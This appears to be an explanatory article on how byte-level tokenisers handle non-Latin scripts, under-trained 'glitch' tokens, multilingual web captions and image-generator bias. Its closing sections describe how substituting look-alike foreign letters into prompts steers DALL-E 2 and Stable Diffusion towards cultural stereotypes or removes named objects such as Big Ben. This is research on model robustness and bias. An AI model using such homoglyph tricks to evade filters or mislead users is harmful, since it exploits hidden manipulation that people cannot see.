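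The last three rows depend on the vocabulary containing all the necessary bytes, which is not guaranteed. *TokEval* (2026), a paper on testing tokenisers, trained several byte-level tokenisers on English text alone and found that three lacked some bytes. The training program took its starting bytes from the sample, so any byte absent from the sample had no token, and merges could not create one. Developers can also leave out byte fallback by oversight, because it is off by default in Hugging Face's widely used Tokenizers library.

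*Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a tokeniser with fewer entries than Unicode has characters must either leave some characters out or allow a model to write invalid bytes.

### A prompt on its way through CLIP's tokeniser

CLIP's tokeniser uses byte-level BPE, and its code is public. OpenMMLab, a project that publishes software for computer vision, includes a copy, which appears in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*. The prompt "A city in bright sunshine" goes through these steps:

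1. **Cleaning.** A library called ftfy repairs text that some program decoded with the wrong encoding, such as Ã© for é. By default it also applies NFC, so a Korean prompt typed as separate letters leaves this step with its syllables recombined. The code then converts HTML codes such as `&amp;` into ordinary characters, twice over, and reduces every run of spaces to one. This prompt passes through unchanged.
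2. **Lower-casing.** The capital A becomes a.
3. **Splitting.** The program cuts the text into runs of letters, single digits and runs of other symbols, and drops the spaces. The prompt becomes five pieces, one for each word.
4. **Bytes.** Each piece becomes a series of UTF-8 bytes, with a mark on the last one to show that the piece ends there.
5. **Merging.** Within each piece, the program joins bytes in the order of its merge list, then looks up the number of every resulting token.
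6. **Framing.** It adds a start and an end marker and fills the remaining positions, up to 77, with zeros.

The article "a" is a single byte, 61, so there is nothing to merge. The program looks up byte 61 with an end mark, which is entry 320.

A Greek capital alpha first makes a difference in step 2, where lower-casing turns it into α, which no longer looks like a Latin a. If the merge list joins its two bytes, CE and B1, the letter becomes one token. Otherwise it becomes two, numbers 138 and 365. Neither encoding includes number 320. The other four words keep their tokens because the spaces had already separated them from the article.

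| | Latin A | Greek alpha | Cyrillic A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As typed | A (U+0041) | Α (U+0391) | А (U+0410) |
| After lower-casing | a (U+0061) | α (U+03B1) | а (U+0430) |
| Bytes | 61 | CE B1 | D0 B0 |
| Tokens | 320 | one merged token, or 138 and 365 | one merged token, or 140 and 364 |

CLIP's tokeniser gives the same output for "Α city in bright sunshine" and "α city in bright sunshine", which both begin with the Greek letter alpha. Readers are more likely to miss the capital alpha because it looks like a Latin A, but this resemblance doesn't affect the tokeniser's output.

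The code also shows that CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 entries, slightly more than the 49,152 that Radford and colleagues give. The entries are the 256 bytes, the same 256 bytes with an end mark, 48,894 merges and the two markers. Numbering starts at zero, so the two markers at the end of the list are 49406 and 49407, which matches the "Hi there" example from Docs.rs.

### How the splitting rule breaks up words

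Step 3 disadvantages whole scripts. The rule keeps runs of letters together, but Unicode classifies vowel signs and combining accents as marks, which CLIP's code treats as "other symbols". The Hindi word हिन्दी ("Hindi") has six code points, three letters and three marks in alternation, so the program cuts it into six pieces before any merging starts. Merges apply only within a piece, so the word needs at least six tokens, no matter how much Hindi was in the tokeniser's training text. With no suitable merges, it needs eighteen. The same happens in Bengali, Tamil and other scripts that write vowels as marks, and in Arabic text with its vowel marks.

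Lower-casing and splitting can also together break up a correctly spelled name. The Turkish spelling of Istanbul begins with a dotted capital, İ. Python, the language of CLIP's code, lower-cases this letter to an ordinary i followed by a combining dot. The dot is a mark, so the splitting rule cuts "İstanbul" into "i", the dot and "stanbul". With a plain I, the name stays in one piece, "istanbul". The Turkish spelling therefore loses whatever CLIP learned from captions with the usual English spelling, even though no character is missing from the vocabulary.

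A developer who only checks whether a script's characters have tokens would miss this damage, because CLIP's tokeniser could still split words into fragments even if its vocabulary contained every necessary letter.

### How much text fits into 77 positions

The start and end markers take two of the 77 positions, leaving 75 for the prompt. English words that are common on the web tend to have their own tokens, so an English prompt can be several dozen words long.

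If the vocabulary has no merges for a script whose letters take three bytes each, the same 75 positions hold 75 / 3 = 25 letters. That is only a handful of Amharic words, even though spaces take up no positions in CLIP because the end marks replace them. The limit is 37 letters for a two-byte script such as Armenian, with one position left over, and 18 characters if each takes four bytes, as most emoji do. These figures are the worst case. How close a real prompt comes to them depends on how much of its script was in the text OpenAI learned the merges from.

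When a prompt is too long, OpenMMLab's copy of the code keeps the first 77 tokens and replaces the last of them with the end marker, without reporting an error. Because it counts tokens rather than characters, it can cut the prompt off partway through a letter. If an Amharic prompt starts with a one-token Latin word, 74 positions remain, enough for 24 letters and the first two bytes of a 25th. The encoder then receives those two bytes, which do not represent any letter.

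Cutting the end off a sentence also does more harm in some languages than in others. English captions usually begin with their subject ("a dog running on the beach"), so the cut removes details. Amharic normally puts the verb at the end of the sentence and descriptions before the noun, so the cut can remove the action or even the thing to be drawn.

### How often tokenisers fall back on bytes

In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested newer vocabularies on 540 MB of public text in 33 languages, which they collected from Wikipedia, web pages, conversations with chatbots, program code and mathematics. They ran the text through the byte-level tokenisers of three language models from Chinese developers: Qwen3.8, with 248,077 vocabulary entries in use, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, with 200,061, and MiniCPM5-2B, with 130,560.

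Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens that consist of one byte between 80 and FF. In valid text such a byte is always part of a longer character, so a token that contains it alone shows that the tokeniser has split a character. They excluded other single-byte tokens because these are ASCII characters, such as digits and punctuation, which take one byte anyway. With Qwen3.8's tokeniser, single-byte tokens make up between 13% and 36% of all tokens, and nearly all of them are ASCII.

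| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (web) | 0.015% | 0.020% | 0.040% |
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Chinese (web) | 0.44% | 0.79% | 2.16% |
| Korean | 1.3% | 1.95% | 3.47% |
| Vietnamese | 0.097% | 4.36% | 13.4% |
| Thai | 0.063% | 13.4% | 0.29% |
| Hebrew | 0.22% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Armenian | 9.84% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

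How often a tokeniser falls back to bytes depends on whether its vocabulary covers the script, which in turn depends on the tokeniser's training text. With Qwen3.8, the fallback rate for Amharic is about 15,000 times that for Russian. The number of bytes per letter does not explain the differences. Thai letters take three bytes and Armenian letters two, yet Qwen3.8 almost never falls back on Thai and does so for about a tenth of Armenian tokens. The language itself doesn't explain them either, since the rate for the same Hebrew text ranges from 0.22% to 43.9% depending on the tokeniser. Vocabulary size is also an unreliable guide, as MiniCPM5-2B has the smallest vocabulary of the three but handles Thai far better than MiniMax-M3.1-Flash does. Text in Latin letters can be affected too. Vietnamese uses many letters with two marks, such as ế, and MiniCPM5-2B breaks up a good share of them.

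In languages that these vocabularies cover well, fallback mostly affects unusual characters. Rare characters such as 讷 and 祯 cause more than four fifths of the cases in Chinese. In Korean, 71% come from syllables outside the vocabulary. In program code, the largest group (39%) consists of invisible control characters that typically result from decoding text with the wrong encoding. So a Chinese prompt about a sunny city will probably stay intact, but one containing a person's name may not.

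For Amharic, the 45% understates how far Qwen3.8's tokeniser breaks up the text, because the count leaves out tokens that hold two bytes of a three-byte letter. Average token length takes these into account. Qwen3.8's Amharic tokens average 1.90 bytes, less than one letter, while its English tokens average 4.43 bytes, or more than four letters. If an image generator combined this vocabulary with CLIP's 75-token limit, a prompt could hold about 330 characters of English or 47 letters of Amharic. With MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, whose Amharic tokens average 1.13 bytes, only about 28 letters would fit, close to the worst case of 25.

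The study is an unreviewed preprint, and for most languages the sample is 10 MB of web pages. That is enough to establish how a fixed tokeniser treats ordinary text, since the same text always gives the same tokens, but too little for the rarest bytes. The rates do not measure how well the models understand any of these languages, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

### Embedding norms as a second measure

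A model could handle loose bytes if its training data had included enough of them. Developers keep that data secret, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the amount in two ways.

First, they multiplied the fallback rates by assumed proportions of languages in the training text. One of their six mixtures is 40% English, 25% Chinese, 15% code, 5% mathematics, 5% conversations and 10% other major languages. In the five mixtures without less common languages, loose bytes above 7F would make up 0.15% to 0.27% of Qwen3.8's training tokens. If a tenth of the text was in less common languages, the share would be 0.66%. Under the mixture described above, the median byte of this kind would have occurred about 19 million times per trillion training tokens.

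Second, they looked at the models' weights. The norm of an embedding is its length as a vector:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

where e₁ to eₙ are the values in the token's row. Before training, all rows hold small random values and have similar, small norms. When a token occurs in the training text, training adjusts its row, and over many adjustments the norm usually grows. If a token never occurs, its row keeps its starting norm or shrinks.

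To use this as a measure, Zhang and colleagues needed rows that were certainly untrained. Qwen3.8's table ends with 243 spare rows, which pad it to a convenient size and correspond to no text. In the 27-billion-parameter version, their median norm is 0.228, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The 112 valid bytes above 7F that occurred in the text sample have a median of 1.07, so they have clearly had plenty of training. Thirteen bytes stand apart, with norms of about 0.23, the same as the spare rows. The same thirteen also stand apart in the other three models that Zhang and colleagues examined.

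The thirteen bytes C0, C1 and F5 to FF never appear in valid UTF-8, so the tokeniser never produced them during training. C0 and C1 fit the pattern for the first byte of a two-byte character, but they could only encode code points up to U+007F. Those code points already have a one-byte form, and the standard forbids the longer one. F5, F6 and F7 fit the pattern for the first byte of a four-byte character, but they would encode numbers from U+140000 upwards, beyond the last code point, U+10FFFF. F8 to FF fit no UTF-8 pattern.

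Of the 128 bytes above 7F, 115 can occur in valid UTF-8. The preprint's introduction gives the number of legal high bytes as 243, which mistakenly includes the 128 ASCII bytes. Its conclusion has the right number.

Norms separate trained from untrained rows well but are a much poorer measure of how much training a row has had. In three of the four models, the norm rises with a token's frequency but falls again for the most common tokens. The estimate from norms was close to the estimate from the text sample for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, about four times lower for Qwen3.8-27B, and too low by a factor of 50 or more for the other two models. Norms also reflect everything that happened after the main training, such as the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

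The individual bytes that make up Amharic text are well trained as tokens, but little of that training involved Amharic. The byte 88, the second byte of all three letters in ሰላም, also occurs in rare Chinese characters and in emoji, and has the same embedding in all of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a script such as Ethiopic has to rely on embeddings shaped mostly by other scripts. To recognise an Amharic letter, the model's later layers must combine several ambiguous tokens, and they can learn to do this only from the Amharic text in the training data. This is a plausible reason for poor results in such languages, but the measurements alone do not establish it.

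### Tokens that training left out

The bytes from F5 to FF are an extreme case of under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Most of the known examples are longer strings. They arise because developers usually train the tokeniser first, on a smaller text collection than the model's. A string that is frequent in the tokeniser's collection gets a token even if it hardly occurs in the model's.

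The most famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's vocabulary. In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins described how this and similar tokens made language models produce bizarre answers. In 2024 Land and Bartolo developed a method for finding such tokens automatically, and Zhang and colleagues later applied it to bytes.

Land and Bartolo first rank the vocabulary by how untrained each token's row looks. For some models, the row's norm is enough. For others, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and treat rows with a high cosine similarity to this average as suspect. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts in which the model could easily repeat any normal token. A token counts as under-trained if the model assigns it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

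On OLMo, whose training data is public, the ranking closely matched actual token counts across the whole range of frequencies. Testing all 49,575 of OLMo's tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, 175 of which were in the top 2% of the ranking. In most models, confirmed under-trained tokens make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

Models that share a tokeniser but not their training text show where the problem comes from:

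| Tokeniser | Model | Confirmed among tested tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokeniser were trained on the same text collection, and almost no under-trained tokens were found in the model. OLMo uses nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has far more. The most likely cause is the mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's, though the comparison is not controlled because the models also differ in size and other respects.

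Two processes affect rare scripts. Some strings are copied across thousands of web pages, and in a language with little other text these can be frequent enough to become tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has one that joins the Hindi words for "Hindi" and "shopping". BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens from its merges. To build a token for the username "TheNitromeFan", GPT-2's tokeniser first built "TheNitrome", which then almost never occurred without the rest. Land and Bartolo suggest that the same process explains many under-trained fragments of characters, because a three-byte letter needs two merges, the first of which produces a fragment.

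Later work has mostly extended these results. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the symptoms into types. In one case, the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct replied with a row of carets when given a token made of a bracket and a backslash. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses the mismatch to infer, from the rare entries of a vocabulary, whether a particular dataset was in the tokeniser's training text. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), under-trained tokens are still seldom identified.

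Under-trained tokens cannot explain all the problems with rare scripts. Land and Bartolo excluded most tokens that represent only part of a character from their test, because no one can type such a fragment into a prompt.

### The same string, cut in two ways

When a model handles a rare character badly, the cause could be the tokeniser or a lack of training text with that character. The two usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An experiment can separate them because the same text can be represented by many token sequences. For example, "cat" could be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. The tokeniser always picks the same sequence for a given text, but a researcher can bypass it and give the model another. *Say Anything but This* (2026) shows that having several token sequences for the same text causes errors in language models by itself. When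 asked to replace a word, the models sometimes produced different tokens that spelled the old word again.

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined five language models with byte-level tokenisers and found between 1,222 and 2,956 tokens in each vocabulary that contain part of a character. One token in Qwen2.5's vocabulary is E0 A4, the first two bytes of a three-byte character. Another is 9F E8 83 BD, a leftover byte followed by the complete Chinese character 能. Together they spell ट能, a Hindi letter and a Chinese character. Hardly anyone would write this, so the two tokens almost certainly never appeared side by side in the model's training data.

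For each model they built up to 100 such pairs from different scripts. They used only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, ranked with Land and Bartolo's indicators, so that under-trained tokens would not distort the result. They asked the model to repeat each string, to explain it in two ways, and to print it as part of a Python list of usernames. A string counted as a failure only if the model reproduced it in none of the four prompts. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with similar amounts of training. They also repeated the test with the original strings, but split them between characters before tokenising, so that ट能 entered the model as the three bytes of ट followed by the token for 能.

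| Model | Pairs of complete tokens | Pairs with fragments | The same strings, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Command-R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

*Share of strings that the model could not reproduce in any of four prompts*

The last two columns are the closest this field has to causal evidence about tokenisation. They use the same model, prompts and characters, and differ only in how the text is cut into tokens. Llama 3.1's failures fell from 48% with the original cuts to 5% with the new ones. If it had failed because it had not learned these characters, or because the combination was absurd, it should have failed just as often with the new cuts. The comparison somewhat favours the original cuts, because the alternative sequences are longer and the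 tokeniser would never produce them, so the model was not trained on them.

With the usual tokens, Qwen2.5's answer about ट能 contained �, the symbol software displays for an unreadable character, followed by the Korean syllable 능 instead of the Chinese character 能. With the other tokenisation, it correctly identified ट as a consonant in the Devanagari script. The model had learned what ट was, but the standard tokenisation prevented it from using that information.

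Command-R is the exception, since its failures rose slightly. All of its test strings contained Hebrew letters, and 81 of the 100 combined Hebrew with Korean. Jang and colleagues therefore tested 38 Hebrew and Korean pairs on Llama 3.1. The new cuts reduced the failures from 32 to 20, so the combination of scripts does not fully explain Command-R's result. They suspect Command-R's vocabulary, which is about twice as large as most of the others, but have no direct evidence. Exaone still failed on half of the strings after the change, so in some models a good part of the difficulty has causes other than where the text is cut.

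Jang and colleagues chose artificial strings that were as unlikely as possible. In ordinary Amharic or Hindi text, a fragment of a letter usually appears next to the fragments that complete it, and a model has had at least some chance to learn these combinations. The 48% therefore does not show how often Llama 3.1 misreads ordinary text. Usernames, product names and lists that mix scripts carry a similar risk, because they can contain characters that rarely appear together.

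All five systems were language models, which can repeat a string when asked. CLIP's text encoder cannot, but the same method would work on it. A researcher could give the encoder the same prompt tokenised in two ways and compare the embeddings, or the pictures a generator makes from them. If a Greek alpha made the picture look more Greek both as one token and as two bytes, the association would not depend on how the letter is tokenised. If only the single token had this effect, the association would come from that token and the captions in which it occurred.

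## What web captions teach a model about scripts

Most of the captions that image models learn from are alt-text, a short description that a web page stores with an image for screen readers and search engines. People write alt-text in their own languages, so the mix of scripts in a caption set depends on which pages the developers collect and which captions they keep.

### From web page to training caption

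OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs, but Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built a similar public set of 5.85 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took images that had alt-text and ran a language detector, CLD3, which labelled each caption as English, another language or undetermined. They discarded captions of fewer than five characters and very small images. They then used CLIP, or a multilingual version of it for captions not in English, to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption. They dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images.

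Two of these rules affect scripts unequally. The Chinese name 长城 ("Great Wall") has only two characters, so a caption containing only that name is too short, while the English name passes. The similarity filter keeps pairs that an existing CLIP model matches. If that model associates Greek letters with Greece, the filter is more likely to keep a caption in Greek letters when the image shows Greece, and models trained on the filtered set may learn the same association.

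| Part of LAION-5B | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 billion | 39.7% |
| More than 100 other languages | 2.26 billion | 38.6% |
| No language detected | 1.27 billion | 21.7% |

Russian is the most common of the other languages, with 10.6% of the pairs in that group, or about 240 million. French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%) follow. The captions without a detected language are mostly short names of products and places.

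Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, including the English part. Captions in that part can still contain non-Latin letters, because the language detector CLD3 assigns one label to a whole caption. "The Acropolis (Ακρόπολη) at sunset" would probably count as English despite its eight Greek letters. The published composition is broken down by language and doesn't include a count of captions like this one.

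Outsiders know less about CLIP's own training data. OpenAI collected it using search queries from English Wikipedia, and CLIP's model card states that OpenAI did not purposefully train or evaluate the model in any other language. But an English query can still find a caption that also contains Greek. OpenAI has not published how many captions contain non-Latin letters, though Struppek and colleagues argue that large collections of web text almost certainly contain some unless developers filter them rigorously. CLIP's embeddings also link non-Latin letters to the cultures that use them, and the model could only have learned those links from captions containing such letters.

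### Mislabelled and mis-decoded text

Language detectors also make mistakes, which can put whole captions in the wrong part of a dataset. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had 51 volunteers check samples of about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five large datasets. The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 of the collections, and in 87 fewer than half the sentences were usable. The collections contain running text and translations rather than captions, but three of the five datasets come from Common Crawl, and one of those, mC4, was sorted by language with CLD3.

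| Dataset | Correct, all languages weighted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Wrong language | Not language at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 9% | 31% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 16% | 11% |

*The last two columns weight all languages equally. In CCAligned, which pairs sentences with translations, a sentence also counts as incorrect if the translation is wrong.*

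The difference between the first two columns shows that the errors are concentrated in the small languages. English and a few other large languages are nearly clean and make up most of the text, so a developer who samples mC4 at random sees few problems. But much of the text labelled Shona is Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian is Twi, a language of Ghana. When Kreutzer and colleagues used CLD3 to pick out the correctly labelled sentence pairs in CCAligned, its average precision was only 40.6%. Captions are usually shorter than web pages, so a detector has less text to work with. Even if one in a thousand captions in LAION-5B's English part were in another language, that would be 2.3 million captions.

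Encoding errors reach CLIP directly because they change the caption text, whereas labels are not part of its input. In one pair from the audit, the English "organic peanut butter" has a Kurdish "translation" consisting only of the symbol �. CLIP's tokeniser can turn Ã© back into é, but � replaces the original bytes, which cannot be recovered from the caption. Kreutzer and colleagues counted such lines together with product codes and other non-language text, so the audit has no separate rate for them.

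### How a letter becomes a clue

Struppek and colleagues attribute the Greek city to associations that CLIP picked up from its captions. A set of ten million mostly English captions, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen:

| | Picture of something Greek | Picture of something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption has a Greek letter | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caption has no Greek letter | 19,200 | 9,979,800 | 9,999,000 |
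| Total | 20,000 | 9,980,000 | 10,000,000 |

*Invented figures, for illustration only*

People who write English captions have little reason to use Greek letters except to name something Greek. Only 0.2% of all the pictures show something Greek, but among those with a Greek letter in the caption the share is 80%, which is 400 times as high. The other 200 captions with Greek letters might contain formulas or the names of American student fraternities.

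CLIP's training objective rewards the text encoder for using this difference. Suppose a batch contains pictures of Athens, Oslo and Lima, and a caption that includes a Greek letter but otherwise fits all three equally well. Without the letter's influence, each picture gets a probability of one third, and the penalty is −log(1/3), or 1.10. If the letter raises the caption's similarity to the Athens picture by 0.1, that picture's probability rises to 68% at a temperature of τ = 0.07. The penalty falls to 0.39 if the caption belongs to Athens and rises to 1.82 if it belongs to one of the other cities. If such captions belong to Athens four times out of five, the average penalty is 0.68, which is below 1.10, so training strengthens the link between the letter and Greece.

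The training objective does not limit this link to Greek words. Many of the captions that created it would be English sentences containing one Greek name, like the one about the Acropolis. If the tokeniser splits such a name into single letters, training also adjusts α's row in the embedding table. When α later replaces the article "a" in a prompt about a sunny city, the encoder receives the same token surrounded by similar English text, and the prompt's embedding moves towards Greece.

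If this explanation is right, some letters should have a stronger effect than others. English captions use π and α in formulas and scientific terms unrelated to Greece. They hardly ever use the accented ή outside Greek words, so ή should make a picture look more Greek than π does.

### Evidence that would settle it

No one has proven which captions gave CLIP this association, or how few would be enough. A researcher could start by counting captions in the English part of LAION-5B, which includes the text of every caption and the address of every image, and filling in the table above with real numbers. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for CLIP's own data.

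A stronger test would be to train two models on the same captions, but leave the Greek captions out for one model. An even stronger test would be to replace every Greek letter with an Armenian one before training. If Armenian letters then made pictures look Greek, the captions would clearly be the cause. Struppek and colleagues report neither caption counts nor training runs of this kind, so their account of how CLIP learned the association remains an inference, though a well-founded one.

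### Training on captions in more languages

Three studies trained models on different language mixes to test how well they recognise things from around the world. The first, *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), used SigLIP, a model like CLIP but with a different loss function. The study trained one version on English captions only, one on captions in all languages, and one on the images from all languages with their captions machine-translated into English. Every version had the same tokeniser and size, processed 10 billion image-caption pairs, and was trained three times from different random starting points.

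The largest of the three studies, *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), presents a way to use the roughly 60% of web captions that an English filter discards. The researchers matched captions in 329 languages against lists of concepts in the same language and limited how often common concepts could appear. English makes up 44% of the resulting dataset, which contains 5 billion pairs according to the paper but 2.5 billion according to Meta's project page (2025).

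Both studies tested the models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs mostly from Western countries, and on photographs of landmarks in 84 countries. Each model compares a photograph with English names and picks the most similar name.

| Study | Training captions | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues | English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Pouget and colleagues | all languages | 66.8% | 46.2% |
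| Pouget and colleagues | all languages, translated into English | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Meta | English only, 13 billion pairs processed | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| Meta | all languages, 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| Meta | all languages, 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% |

*Meta's figures are for its largest model, ViT-H/14*

Models trained only on English data are worse at recognising where a photograph was taken. One such model, trained by Pouget and colleagues, mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. They also used image embeddings to predict each photograph's country. With 25 example photographs per country from GeoDE, a set of everyday objects from six world regions, accuracy was 23% for the English-only model and 37% for the multilingual one.

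The effect on ImageNet is less consistent. In Meta's runs, the multilingual captions lowered the score when the number of pairs stayed at 13 billion, and raised it only when the model processed more than twice as many. A smaller model, ViT-L/14, lost accuracy even then, falling from 79.5% to 78.8%. On landmarks, 13 of the 16 points gained came without extra training. For a small model, Pouget and colleagues found a compromise that takes less compute. They trained the model on translated captions for five sixths of the run and on English ones for the rest, which brought ImageNet back to 70.3% and kept landmarks at 45.9%.

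Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. Filtering by image-caption similarity left mostly English captions, so they translated all the captions into English before filtering. Without using a larger model, they raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.6% to 32.9%, and to 33.6% when they combined the original and translated captions. Accuracy on GeoDE in the region where the model did worst rose from 68.8% to 72.5%.

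When Nguyen and colleagues translated the captions but kept the same images, which the filter had chosen using the original captions, ImageNet accuracy fell to 30.4%. The gain from translation therefore came from images that the filter would otherwise have removed. The small scale may explain why their ImageNet results differ from those of Pouget and colleagues. Their filtered English-only set had only 16 million pairs, so training repeated each one several times, and new images helped more than further repeats.

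### Cultural coverage and sensitivity to characters

These results concern which places and objects a model recognises. The tests compare photographs with correctly typed names, or use the image encoder alone, and none replaces a Latin letter with a look-alike. A model that recognises the Milad Tower can still draw a Greek city when a Greek alpha replaces one Latin "a" in the prompt. Better coverage could even make the effect more visible, because a model trained on more images of Greece can draw it more convincingly.

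The three versions in *No Filter* share a tokeniser, so they would suit a test of single characters. If the script-as-clue explanation is right, the English-only version should link Greek letters to Greece most strongly. The link should be weaker in the multilingual version, which was trained on Greek letters paired with all kinds of pictures. The version trained on translations had very few Greek letters in its training data, so it should respond to them weakly or erratically. Meta's models are less suitable because the multilingual recipe also introduced a new tokeniser, with 900,000 vocabulary entries.

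Struppek and colleagues propose multilingual training as a remedy because they found no significant link between scripts and cultures in M-CLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP. However, M-CLIP did not learn from multilingual web captions. *uCLIP* (2025) explains that M-CLIP's developers used texts paired with their translations to train a new text encoder to reproduce the embeddings of CLIP's text encoder. The Greek for "a dog on a beach" had to get the same embedding as the English, so this training did not link Greek letters to pictures of Greece.

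Captions from Greek web pages would be less neutral, because those pages show Greece more often than other pages do. Suppose the invented set above gains 100,000 captions written in Greek, a tenth of them for pictures of Greek subjects. The share of Greek subjects among captions with Greek letters would fall from 80% to about 11%. That is 36 times their share in the whole set, so the training objective would still reward a model for treating a Greek letter as a clue to a Greek subject.

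## How one look-alike letter changes a generated image

The Greek city comes from what Struppek and colleagues describe as the first study of how image generators respond to non-Latin characters, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in December 2023. They used DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's web interface between August and December 2022, and ran Stable Diffusion, mostly version 1.5, on their own computers. A single foreign letter in a minor word gave the picture the look of a culture associated with that letter, while one in the name of an object could make the object disappear.

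### A foreign letter in a minor word

DALL-E 2 draws women of various backgrounds when given the prompt "A photo of an actress". Struppek and colleagues replaced the o in "of" with the Korean letter ㅇ, the Arabic letter heh (ه) or the zero of India's Oriya script (୦). The model then drew women whose facial features, clothing and jewellery matched Korean, Arab or Indian stereotypes, respectively.

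The prompt "A city in bright sunshine" gave similar results. When its first letter was a Greek alpha, two of the four pictures resembled Athens, with Mount Lycabettus in view. When it was the Scandinavian letter Å, DALL-E 2 drew small, colourful houses by the water, as in Bergen or Trondheim. DALL-E 2 normally draws American flags for "A photo of a flag". It drew Greek flags when the prompt began with a Greek alpha, and the flags of many European countries when it began with a Cyrillic А.

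The Greek and Cyrillic letters look the same as the Latin ones, but an attentive reader could spot the ring on Å or the dot under ọ (U+1ECD), another letter that appears throughout the study. This makes no difference to the model, but it matters for detection, because Unicode classifies both Å and ọ as Latin letters and a test for mixed scripts would miss them.

A character can be associated with more than one culture. The letter ọ, which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African. Struppek and colleagues found clearer effects for characters that belong to a single, narrowly defined culture, such as Greek letters.

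### A foreign letter in the name of an object

In the preprint, Struppek and colleagues also tested DALL-E 2 with foreign letters in the most important word of a prompt. In "Big Ben in the rain", they replaced the B of "Ben" with the Cyrillic В (U+0412), and DALL-E 2 drew various rainy places without Big Ben or a similar monument. Replacing an l with the Arabic letter alef removed the Great Wall from a foggy scene. To remove New York, they had to change both words, replacing the N with a Greek nu and the Y with a Greek upsilon.

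A simple explanation is that the Cyrillic letter makes CLIP's tokeniser break up the word "ben", just as a Cyrillic letter broke up "cat" in the toy vocabulary. The words "in the rain" keep their usual tokens, so the pictures still show rain.

The evidence for this second effect is thinner, and the journal article leaves it out. The preprint shows three DALL-E 2 prompts with four pictures each. An early version also contains examples from Stable Diffusion and a test of CLIP alone on real photographs of Athens, Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and Vietnamese dumplings. Putting foreign letters in the subject's name markedly reduced the similarity between the correct caption and the photographs, though M-CLIP was fairly robust. Struppek and colleagues write that they could hide any object with letters from any non-Latin script, but they give no success rate.

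### Measuring the look of a culture

Struppek and colleagues tested the first effect systematically. They wrote 30 prompts with a gap in each, such as "A small … town". Ten were about people, ten about buildings and places, and ten about other things that vary between cultures, such as food, clothing and religion. They generated pictures from each prompt with the gap closed ("A small town") and with a foreign character in it ("A small ο town", with a Greek omicron).

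Stable Diffusion lets the user fix the random starting noise with a number called a seed. Struppek and colleagues used the same seed for both pictures in a pair, so the character was the only difference between them. They made 100 pictures for each prompt and character, up from ten in the preprint. DALL-E 2 had no seed setting and charged for every query, so they made only four pictures per prompt with it, and those results vary much more.

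They then needed to measure how Greek a picture looks. They used OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, to compare each picture with a version of the prompt that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town". Their measure, Relative Bias, is the average relative increase in similarity:

Relative Bias = (1/N) × Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the prompt that names the culture, xᵢ is the picture from the plain prompt, x̃ᵢ is the picture from the prompt with the foreign character, and S is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

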